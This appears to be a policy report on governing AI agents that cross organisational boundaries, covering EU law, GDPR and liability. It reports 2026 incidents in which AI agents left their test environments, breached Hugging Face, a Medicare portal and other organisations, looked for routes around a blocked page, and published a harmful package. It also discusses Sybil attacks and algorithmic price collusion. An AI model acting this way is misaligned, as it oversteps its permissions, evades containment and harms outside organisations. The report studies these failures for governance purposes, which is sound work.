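Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during cyber security evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) says that Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations. They should have reached only the targets that Anthropic had prepared. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

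Much less evidence is available about Google. The last paragraph of bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news article about the Medicare case, reports that Google's model Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cyber security test in May 2026. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's tests went back to April. A single paragraph is weak support, and it doesn't give the date when Google told the companies.

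Google's testing partner was Irregular, a company that evaluates the cyber abilities of AI models. Irregular was also involved in a case at Meta. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has had incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI says were separate from the Hugging Face breach.

When a developer uses an outside tester, the developer has the model, the tester may control the environment where it runs, and the organisation that the agent enters may know neither of them. Unless the developer and the tester agree beforehand who will investigate and who will notify outsiders, each could reasonably expect the other to do it. A council that asks an integrator to test an agent against a supplier's portal would need the same agreement.

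### How long outsiders waited

The table gives the intervals that the published dates allow. Dates for Services Australia follow Australian time.

| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees rule-breaking by agents → agents enter Hugging Face | About 26 May to 11 July | About 46 |
| Agents enter Hugging Face → Hugging Face discloses the breach | 11 to 16 July | 5 |
| Agents enter Hugging Face → OpenAI tells Hugging Face | 11 to 20 July | 9 |
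| OpenAI links its agents to the breach → OpenAI tells Hugging Face | 20 July | 0 |
| Agent enters Medicare portal → OpenAI documents it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI documents the intrusion → OpenAI emails Services Australia | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 |
| Agent enters Medicare portal → OpenAI emails Services Australia | 19 June to 10 September | 83 |
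| Services Australia receives the email → Prime Minister's office learns of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Agent enters Medicare portal → government tells the public | 19 June to 24 September | 97 |
| Anthropic's earliest test in the disclosure → Anthropic tells the public | April to 30 July | 91 to 120 |

TechRadar gives the delay for Services Australia as 84 days, probably because it mixed time zones. It counts from 18 June, the US date of the intrusion, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. Counting from 19 June, the Australian date of the intrusion, gives 83 days.

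OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. One likely reason is that Hugging Face had already announced a breach and was looking for the culprit. Only OpenAI knew about the Services Australia incident, so nobody was pressing it for an answer. OpenAI also needed time to check what its agent had done, and it was sorting through a huge number of past runs. That could explain a delay before a full report, but not why OpenAI could not have sent a short preliminary warning in August.

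When OpenAI published its report on Hugging Face on 26 August, with its plans for faster escalation, it had already known about the Medicare intrusion for at least two weeks. It emailed Services Australia 15 days later.

Late notice can do harm even if the agent itself does little. Until Services Australia repaired the portal, anybody else who found the same weakness could have used it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that figure is even roughly right, 29 days is a very long time to leave an agency unaware of a weakness in its website. Hugging Face faced less danger of this kind because it had contained the attack before OpenAI called. OpenAI's notice identified the attacker and gave Hugging Face a way to check whether it had found everything.

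### How often this happens

The known incidents cannot show how often such incidents happen, because nobody outside the developers knows how many runs passed without trouble. Even a very low rate could harm many outsiders. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and if one run in a million led to an intrusion, a billion runs would produce 1,000 intrusions. METR has documented dozens of other cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but the cases vary in kind and not all reached another organisation.

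In a study from August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, this result is consistent with an underlying rate of about 4 to 15 per cent. The affected runs averaged nearly two actions each, so the 19 actions are not 19 separate failures.

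The figure suggests that unsanctioned actions are not so rare that they take billions of attempts to appear. A developer or buyer that ran a similar test with 122 of its own tasks would have a reasonable chance of seeing one. But the figure applies to the models, tasks and safeguards that the Institute used, so it does not predict how often a commercial scheduling agent would step outside its permissions. An unsanctioned action also need not involve breaking into anything or harming anyone.

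### A theft through a commercial chat agent

Drift is a chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft. Businesses put it on their websites to talk to potential customers, and connect it to their own records, which it can use and update. Each connection relies on an access token, which lets Drift in without a person logging in each time. In August 2025, attackers stole these tokens and used them to get into the records of many of the businesses that used Drift.

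The chat agent made no choices in this incident, and an ordinary program with the same connections would have created the same danger. The case is relevant because it shows what persistent capability can mean after an ordinary purchase. Each customer had allowed Drift into its own systems for a limited business purpose, but those systems accepted the tokens from anyone who held them. A customer could have reviewed its own connection carefully and still not have known how many others depended on the same supplier's security.

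The council's integrator may hold logins to suppliers' portals on behalf of dozens of councils. Anyone who stole them could alter bookings in several portals at once, and the suppliers would see only valid logins. The council can reduce this risk by asking for credentials that expire after each task and by finding out who can cancel them at night or at the weekend.

### What carries over to agents that organisations buy

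Most of the 2026 incidents happened before any step in a purchase. There was no buyer to specify a task, no acceptance test and no official to authorise the system, so the incidents cannot show that those steps failed. A supporter of current procurement rules could fairly say that the rules had not yet been applied.

OpenAI adds that its customers get protections that the test agents lacked. After the breach, it measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. It also ran its automatic review system on records from the incident, which flagged many of the dangerous actions. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran both checks itself, after it knew what to look for. The hundredfold reduction is also hard to interpret without the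 starting rate.

A buyer may not get those protections either. The council's agent runs in the integrator's software under the integrator's instructions, not in ChatGPT. The council would need to ask which of the developer's safeguards remain active in the integrator's product and whether anyone has tested the combination.

The Medicare case is the more useful warning for procurement because the agent looked harmless. It collected published health statistics, so an official assessing it would probably have rated its impact as low, whereas an agent that tests cyber security would obviously attract caution. The trouble began when a website blocked a request and the agent looked for another way in. Buyers can test for this quite cheaply. The council could give its agent a copy of the supplier's portal with some pages blocked, ask for information found only on those pages, and check that the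 agent stops and reports the block.

The comparison with procurement is closer for outsiders. Services Australia was in the same position with OpenAI's agent as the hospital is with the council's, because no one had promised by contract to warn it.

### Were these configuration errors?

A sceptic could say that these incidents came from ordinary security failures rather than anything specific to agents. Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured. OpenAI gave many of its agents one shared credential, saw signs of trouble for weeks and let the evaluations continue. Hugging Face users had left credentials where anyone could find them, and an Australian government portal had a weakness that its owner had missed. Security staff have long known how to deal with most of these problems by limiting each program's access, separating systems, acting on alerts and keeping secrets off the public internet.

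OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own claim about a past event, but it fits the record of missed signals. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have prevented the July breach, and doing so required no new theory of AI. For an organisation with a limited budget, ordinary security work is probably still the best place to start.

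The explanation is incomplete, though. After OpenAI found the compromise on 5 July, it did much of what good practice requires by taking the service offline, removing the shared credential from new work, blocking the vulnerable paths and rebuilding the system. Within two days of the rebuild, agents had reached the internet by a different route, and they went on to exploit previously unknown flaws. Administrators cannot install a fix before it exists, but they can add further barriers so that a single flaw is not enough to get through, which OpenAI now says it is doing.

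A configuration error also explains only how an agent was able to leave its environment. An ordinary program that collects statistics normally records an error and stops when it reaches a closed page, even on a badly protected website. The Medicare agent kept looking for a way around. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach partly to similar persistence by models that could not complete their tasks as intended. It calls the combination of causes rare and unexpected, but that description is less convincing because the Medicare intrusion had happened three weeks earlier, on a task unrelated to hacking.

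The configuration argument is least useful to the affected organisations. They cannot inspect a developer's sandbox, correct its settings or prepare for a test they don't know about. Services Australia could have protected its portal better and watched its logs more closely, but it could not have shortened the delay of at least 29 days between OpenAI learning of the intrusion and writing to it.

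## Who should govern an environment that several organisations' agents use?

OpenAI controlled the agent that entered the Medicare statistics portal, and Services Australia controlled the portal, but neither had authority over both. The problem gets harder when more organisations send agents into the same systems, because the agents can together cause harm that none of them would cause alone. The developer, the deployer, the environment owner, a shared body or a public regulator could govern the environment, but none of them can do so fully. Which of them comes closest depends mostly on whether the organisations know each other and have accepted common rules.

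### Three settings

Reid and colleagues classify systems of agents by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose any rules it likes. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules but run their own agents. In an open environment, agents may interact without any shared rules.

A single outside agent can end singular governance. A company may govern every customer-service agent in its system until a customer sends an agent of their own, perhaps without saying so. The system then contains an agent that the company does not govern.

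The council's agent currently deals with people and ordinary software. Suppose the supplier adds a booking agent to its portal. If the council and the supplier have agreed rules for both agents, their arrangement is federated. If the council's agent searches the web for other fitters and negotiates with whatever agent replies, it is working in an open environment. The council decides whether to allow this, however capable or limited the agent is.

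Federated arrangements also differ in who writes the rules. Contributors to the open-source project OpenClaw, many of whom use coding agents, work under a common licence and submit their code to the project's maintainers for review. Sellers whose pricing agents compete on Amazon work under terms that Amazon sets.

The table shows how some common controls change between settings.

| Task | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
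|---|---|---|---|
| Settle what "confirmed" means | The organisation decides | The agreement defines it for every member | Each side interprets the word for itself |
| Stop a harmful agent | The organisation shuts it down | Its owner shuts it down, or the platform suspends it | Others can only refuse to deal with it |
| Find out what happened | The organisation reads its own logs | Members join up their signed logs | Nobody can require the other side to keep logs |
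| Test the whole system | The organisation tests its agents together | Members run joint tests in a shared test environment | Testers play the part of a hostile stranger |
| Undo a mistaken deal | The organisation corrects its own records | Members use a cooling-off period or a dispute process | The other side has to agree, or a court has to order it |

Under singular governance, the deployer can keep logs, run tests and suspend agents on its own. Under federated governance, it depends on other members to keep logs, join tests and respect suspensions. In an open environment, it controls little beyond its own agent. Reid and colleagues describe two opposite ways to respond. An organisation can restrict the agent to a narrow task and have it treat everyone it meets as untrustworthy, or it can give the agent more freedom and have it follow voluntary standards, so that it can find and check other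 agents that follow them too. Organisations can restrict their agents today, but the voluntary standards need registries and reputation systems that are largely immature.

### The pattern nobody sees

Reid and colleagues identify a population-scale monitoring gap in the federated setting. Each organisation can see everything its own agents do and still miss the pattern that all the organisations' agents produce together.

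Suppose 30 councils have 100 residents between them who each need one fitting visit this week, and three suppliers have 50 slots each. The 150 slots are more than enough. But for each resident, the council's agent reserves a slot with all three suppliers while it waits for the hospital to confirm a discharge, then cancels the two it does not need. Reservations for the first 50 residents fill all 150 slots. The other 50 cannot be booked until the cancellations come through, and some of them stay in hospital longer.

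Each council's logs show that its agent followed instructions, and each supplier sees a full diary and then many cancellations. To find the cause, someone would have to notice that one resident held three slots, but the suppliers have good privacy and competition reasons not to compare their customers' names.

Pricing software provides evidence that independent programs can produce a harmful pattern. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36 per cent after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. An auditor who examined one station might have found only a program that responded sensibly to a competitor's price. The stations profited from the pattern, so they had little reason to look for it. Their algorithms were not agents built on language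 models, but such agents have also converged on high prices in simulations.

A marketplace operator can close much of the gap under federated governance. It can require members to share data, look for prices that move together, and slow or suspend trading when they do. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the trigger levels secret so that agents cannot stay just below them. Data sharing would give the operator sensitive information about every member, which is a problem if the operator also competes with them. In an open environment, no platform sits between the agents, so nobody starts with a view of them all. Methods for detecting patterns from partial records are at an early stage.

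Coordination between companies' agents was still rare in mid-2026, so this concern is mostly about the future. But organisations will find it easier to agree on shared monitoring before they come to depend on the benefits their agents get from working without it.

### The developer

Whoever governs a shared environment should be able to see what agents do and stop them when necessary. They also need legitimate authority over the people affected, because being able to stop an agent doesn't give them the right to decide for others. They should also share in the losses when something goes wrong, because a party that loses nothing from harm has less reason to prevent it.

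The model's developer can see more than any other single company. If all 30 councils use agents built on the same model, the developer could in principle notice the triple bookings and correct them everywhere at once. OpenAI made a similar argument when it defended its Pentagon agreement by pointing to safeguards it runs itself.

The developer's view is incomplete if some of the councils use a competitor's model, and a contract may forbid the developer from comparing its customers' data. The developer also can no longer stop an agent once it has handed over a copy of the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

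The more serious objection is that nobody affected chose the developer to govern. Services Australia, for example, had to wait for OpenAI to tell it about the Medicare intrusion. A developer that mishandles an incident may lose customers and reputation, but it may never hear about the harm to a resident stuck in hospital.

### The deployer

The deployer decides what its agent is for, gives it permissions, benefits from its work and can withdraw it without asking anyone. Reid and colleagues say that every agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions, just as leaders answer for their teams. US federal purchasing rules similarly make the buying agency responsible for assessing and monitoring what it buys. A council has an additional claim to govern because its residents elect it, though that gives it no authority over the hospital's patients who live elsewhere.

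Relying on deployers to restrain their agents is a weak safeguard because restraint can put them at a disadvantage. If one council tells its agent to reserve only one slot per resident while other councils' agents keep reserving three, its residents will wait longer. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails for this reason, and that the shared framework has to enforce limits on a shared resource. When agents collude on prices, the deployer gains because its customers pay more.

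So deployers should answer for their own agents, but they cannot be expected to protect an environment that rewards them for overusing it.

### The environment owner: Amazon v. Perplexity

An environment owner can claim the right to decide who enters its systems. Amazon made this claim in court against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Customers can ask it to shop on Amazon through their own accounts. Writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge Milan Smith (2026) explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

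Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and repeated this after the launch. Perplexity decided not to have the Assistant identify itself with a user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends to a website. The label would have allowed Amazon to block the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge granted an injunction but indicated that the decision was close. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

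Both sides accepted that the customer had given permission. They disagreed about who was entering Amazon's computers.

Perplexity's Assistant acts autonomously and, by Perplexity's own description, "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity's servers direct it, so Amazon argued that its actions were Perplexity's. Amazon relied on a 2016 case that Facebook had won against Power Ventures, which kept causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Consent from Facebook's users had not protected Power Ventures.

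Perplexity said that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's site. No Perplexity computer connected to Amazon's servers, since Amazon sent its pages to the customer's computer and only screenshots went on to Perplexity. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details. It also said that any intent behind a purchase was the customer's.

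The court agreed with Perplexity on the evidence so far. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or company, and the court treated the Assistant as a tool that the customer used to enter Amazon's systems. The judges quoted a technical explanation from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), written for the digital rights group and others including Mozilla. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity enter those systems.

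Amazon asked the court to reconsider, saying the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the association complained that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and had left it unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does.

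The appeals court rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case now returns to the district court, according to the trade site Everything-PR. Amazon has lost its temporary ban but could still win the case with better evidence of Perplexity's control.

The ruling also does not give agents a general right of entry. Smith limited it to the meaning of "access" in these laws and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as a tort (a civil wrong like negligence). He noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could presumably use them to forbid shopping through an agent, but it would then have to enforce that rule against customers it wants to keep. It would also have to recognise the agents, which is difficult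 when they do not identify themselves.

The best argument for giving control to an environment's owner is that the owner can act immediately and often has to deal with the damage. But Amazon's evidence of damage was thin. It said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and the court found this harm too abstract. Amazon's security expert described only one risk involving a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

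Owners can also control access to protect their own business. Amazon launched its own agent products in 2025, and Perplexity says Amazon objects to Comet because agents do not look at its advertising. An owner with an unlimited right to exclude agents could shut out competitors and leave customers with only its own product. The court said the injunction would "impair consumer choice". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* says the Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the laws.

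*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes that agents identify themselves and that, in return, platforms justify any restrictions. This would partly address each side's complaint.

The hospital has a stronger claim to govern its environment than Amazon does. A false entry in its calendar can affect a patient's care, and the hospital has no shopping agent to promote. It can also enforce its decision more easily, by giving the council's agent a separate login that it can cancel. If the agent used a council officer's login, the hospital, like Amazon, would have trouble telling the agent from the officer. Even with full control of the calendar, the hospital could not see that agents elsewhere had reserved three slots for each resident.

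### A shared body with binding rules

Payment-card networks show how organisations without a contract between them can still follow common rules. A cardholder's bank and a shop's bank both join a network such as Visa or Mastercard and accept its rules. The shop accepts the relevant rules through its contract with its own bank. If the cardholder disputes a purchase, the cardholder's bank can reclaim the money through a procedure called a chargeback. The network's rules settle in advance who bears many of the losses, and the network can penalise a member that breaks the rules.

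A similar body for discharge planning could include councils, hospitals and suppliers. Its rules could limit each resident to one reserved slot, define "confirmed" and make the council compensate the hospital for an agent's mistake. The hospital would have a claim under the membership rules even though it has no contract with the integrator. Mastercard's Agent Pay is a step towards this kind of shared governance because it brings agents' purchases into a card network.

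Reid and colleagues come closest to supporting this option, though they make no policy recommendations. They assign to the shared framework most of the controls that a deployer loses when it leaves singular governance. They compare this arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within a framework from the International Civil Aviation Organization.

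An airline cannot avoid international aviation standards by declining to join the organisation that sets them, because the organisation's members are states, which apply the standards through their own laws. A card network has authority only over those who accept its contracts, but it can enforce its rules because most shops would lose sales if they stopped taking cards. A new body for scheduling agents would have no such power over suppliers unless the councils and hospitals agreed to buy only from its members. They could do that because they provide much of the suppliers' work.

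Outsiders such as residents have less protection because they would not be members, and a body run by suppliers might set rules that suit suppliers. Even businesses inside such a system can feel they had little choice, as merchants' long legal battles with Visa and Mastercard over fees show. A shared body is also a poor choice for stopping price collusion if all its voting members profit from high prices.

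Several governing bodies may exist, with incompatible systems. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built with Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's tools may be unable to share infrastructure if those companies adopt different standards. A council could then need a separate membership for each group of suppliers.

### A public regulator

Financial regulators faced a similar problem when banks came to depend on a few technology companies. They could supervise each bank, but a failure at one cloud company could affect many banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the European financial supervisory authorities designate a technology supplier as critical. They consider how much disruption its failure would cause, which institutions rely on it and how easily those institutions could replace it.

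One of the authorities then oversees the supplier directly and can demand records and carry out inspections. If the supplier refuses, the authority can charge it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. The authority can only recommend security improvements, but as a last resort national regulators can make banks suspend their use of the supplier.

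In November 2025, the authorities published their first list of critical suppliers, which had 19 entries, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Those groups also develop AI models, but they were listed as technology suppliers to the financial sector. The list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing models.

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the financial regulators then make and enforce rules for them. This regime took effect in January 2025. By January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee was urging it to designate AI and cloud providers.

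The Committee supports public regulation, as does the Australian government, which plans to create an AI safety regulator. Tillipman makes a related case for public law. The best argument for a regulator is that it can demand records from every side. Without needing anyone's consent, it could get booking records from 30 councils and three suppliers, find the triple reservations and order a limit. Its authority would come from a legislature that also represents the residents.

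DORA would need changes to do this job, because it is designed to keep financial services running and secure. An agent can make a harmful entry in another organisation's system even when the service from the agent's supplier is working perfectly. The council's integrator would also be far too small to count as critical, and DORA does not cover hospitals. The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on suppliers and users of AI.

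Regulators are also slow. The European authorities published their first list ten months after DORA began to apply, whereas a fault in an agent can spread in minutes. A regulator also does not bear the losses when it acts too late or bans something useful, though ministers and voters may blame it.

The table applies the four tests to all five candidates.

| Candidate | Can it see the conduct? | Can it stop it? | Does it have legitimate authority over those affected? | Does it bear the cost of failure? |
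|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Across many customers, but only for its own model | Yes, if it hosts the model | Little, since those affected did not choose it | Partly, through lost customers and reputation |
| Deployer | Only for its own agent | Yes, for its own agent | Over its own staff and, for a council, its residents | Partly, and it may profit from the harm |
| Environment owner | Inside its own systems, though it may not recognise an agent | Yes, if it can identify the agent or cancel its login | Over its own systems, less clearly over a customer's choice of agent | Often a large share |
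| Shared body | Across its members, if they share data | Yes, by suspending members | Over members who agreed to its rules | As its rules provide |
| Public regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Yes, but usually slowly | The strongest claim, within its own country or sector | Little beyond public blame |

The hospital, as the environment's owner, can block a login in seconds but sees only its own calendar. A regulator could see across all the organisations but might take months to act. A shared body could connect the two, provided the organisations with the most to lose have a real vote. This is probably the best option for a group of known councils, hospitals and suppliers. The regulator would then deal with members who collude and with harm to outsiders.

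### Polycentric governance and Ostrom's conditions

Dividing the work this way is a form of polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in one domain. The hospital would control its calendar, the shared body would set booking rules and the regulator would enforce the law. Reid and colleagues use the term for open environments, where organisations voluntarily adopt common standards and build the systems to support them.

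The political scientist Elinor Ostrom is the best-known source for the claim that such arrangements can work. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water, some for centuries. Many had avoided ruining the resource without dividing it into private property or handing it to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared pasture than they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could check this easily because they knew whose cows were whose.

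Ostrom found eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to share:

- Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors answer to the users, or are users themselves.
- Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
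- Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise.
- Large systems have several layers of organisation.

The councils could meet most of these. They know each other, the number of slots is clear, and a council that breaks the rules will still need fitters next month. The shared body could warn it, then limit its bookings, then suspend it.

The conditions are much harder to meet when the participants are unknown and can easily create identities. In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. If the rule is one slot per resident, an agent could get three slots for one resident by registering under three names and reserving one slot with each, and nobody could tell who had broken the rule.

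Penalties that increase with each offence would fail as well. Suppose an agent gets a warning for its first offence, a week's suspension for its second and a permanent ban for its third. If it can change its name freely, it can do so after each warning, and every offence will be treated as its first. The heavier penalties would fall only on honest participants that kept their names.

False identities can undermine monitoring and voting. They can report good experiences with one another until an agent looks trustworthy and real complaints are lost among the praise. If each identity has a vote, the party that controls the most identities can set the rules. Reid and colleagues add that language models that summarise reputations tend to give praise more weight than criticism. They found no reputation system in use that had overcome both problems.

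It is unclear how many agents have false identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person, so the number of agents is a poor measure of the number of people. Reid and colleagues treat this ratio as some evidence of fabricated identities, but it does not show how many were false, because a person can run many agents for honest reasons.

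Even known participants may need enforced rules. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution, models given neutral instructions quickly depleted the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. They were not told to conserve the resource, so the result is better evidence of what happens without a rule than of whether models can follow one. It still gives a council reason to doubt that its agent will leave slots for others without being told.

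One way to restore Ostrom's conditions is to make new identities expensive. Each agent's owner could pay a deposit and lose it if the shared body expelled the agent. The owner would then have to pay another deposit for the agent to return. The amount would be hard to set, because a deposit high enough to deter a large company might exclude a small charity. The body could instead link every agent to a verified organisation and give each organisation one vote, one record of offences and one booking allowance. This would require an identity system that all the participants trust, and no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials exists yet.

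Ostrom's conditions therefore support a shared body for organisations that know each other, but they offer little reassurance about agents dealing with strangers on the open internet. Until identities are harder to fake, a council should keep its agent off the open internet or give it a task so narrow that a dishonest stranger can do little damage.

Emergencies are difficult even for well-organised groups. If a fault spreads through several marketplaces and tool registries, no single operator can stop it everywhere, and Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for an emergency shutdown. Members of a shared body could agree in advance not to sue each other over a shutdown, but only legislation could protect them against claims from outsiders.

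## What do existing laws require, and who is liable for harm across a boundary?

The council and the hospital have no shared body yet, so the hospital has to rely on general law. Some laws impose duties on AI companies and their customers before anything goes wrong, and others determine who pays afterwards. Unlike a procurement contract, these laws can protect people who never signed anything, but they protect individuals much better than organisations. If the council's agent wiped part of the hospital's calendar, a patient harmed as a result would probably have a stronger claim than the hospital. To apply the EU rules, this section assumes that the council and the hospital are in Germany.

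### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. In the council example, the integrator is the agent's provider and the council is its deployer. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, for which the Act sets separate duties.

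The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential services. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and check that it meets the Act's requirements before supplying it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An agent that only books fitters probably isn't high-risk, because it does not decide who gets a rail, and the council would then have very few duties under the Act.

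The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them six days before they took effect. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies the Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products. A two-year contract for a high-risk agent that starts in January 2027 would run for 11 months before the duties applied.

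The Omnibus's delay does not cover providers of systems that interact directly with people, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The integrator therefore already has to make sure that a fitter who exchanges messages with the agent knows it is an AI system. It is doubtful whether a nurse who reads a calendar entry is interacting directly with the agent.

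Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, give useful information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, secure the models and report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties can help the integrator build a safer agent, but none of them requires the developer to tell the hospital anything.

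The hospital is neither a provider nor a deployer of the council's agent. Like anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, it can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. But the Act gives it no right to approve the agent, see its logs or claim compensation.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

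If a council officer told the council's agent to decide which residents qualify for free rails, that one instruction would change the agent's purpose. The agent would probably become a high-risk system and the council would become its provider. The council would then be responsible for the documentation, risk management and checks that normally fall on a software company.

The Omnibus spelled out what the original provider must give when this happens, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An integrator can easily add that condition to its standard terms. The council could then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them.

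Article 25 is more helpful to small integrators. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its model and tools must agree in writing on what information, access and help the provider will get. This would give a small integrator some promises it might be unable to negotiate with a large developer. The rule exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models.

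An integrator that alters a model can become the provider of the altered version, but only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one third of the compute (amount of calculation) used to train the original model. Few integrators would come close to that. But *Privacy Collapse* found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's privacy protections, so compute is a poor guide to whether an altered model is still safe.

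It is also unclear when a series of small changes becomes a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this question in June 2026. Gradual changes through an agent's memory are especially hard to classify.

### Personal data that an agent moves

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the council's agent whether or not it is high-risk. A controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a controller must collect data for stated purposes and may not reuse it in ways that conflict with them.

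Several data protection authorities have applied these ideas to agents. Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor in November 2025, followed by publications from the UK, Spanish and Turkish authorities between January and March 2026. The Spanish publication, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026), is particularly relevant to the council because it deals with organisations' use of agents under the GDPR, although a German authority could take a different view.

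Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* reports that controllers remain responsible when they use an agent. A service that processes personal data to make the agent work is typically a processor, so the integrator and the developer's cloud are probably both processors. When an agent consults another organisation's records, the exchange may instead be between two controllers. The hospital is a controller because it decides how to use its own patient records, and the supplier may also be a controller for its bookings.

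The council cannot treat the supplier as part of its own office, because the supplier may have its own purposes for the resident's data. Both need a lawful reason for the exchange, and the council should send only her availability, without mentioning her dialysis. Information about her dialysis is health data, which also has extra protection under the GDPR.

Agents make some ordinary safeguards hard to follow. A controller must have a contract with each processor, but an agent that picks its own tools could send a resident's details to a translation service that has no contract with the controller. Memory causes a different problem. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* says that storing large amounts of data "just in case" can conflict with purpose limitation. It also warns of purpose drift when one agent serves several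 activities. If the council also used its scheduler for housing complaints, the dialysis note could turn up in a rent dispute.

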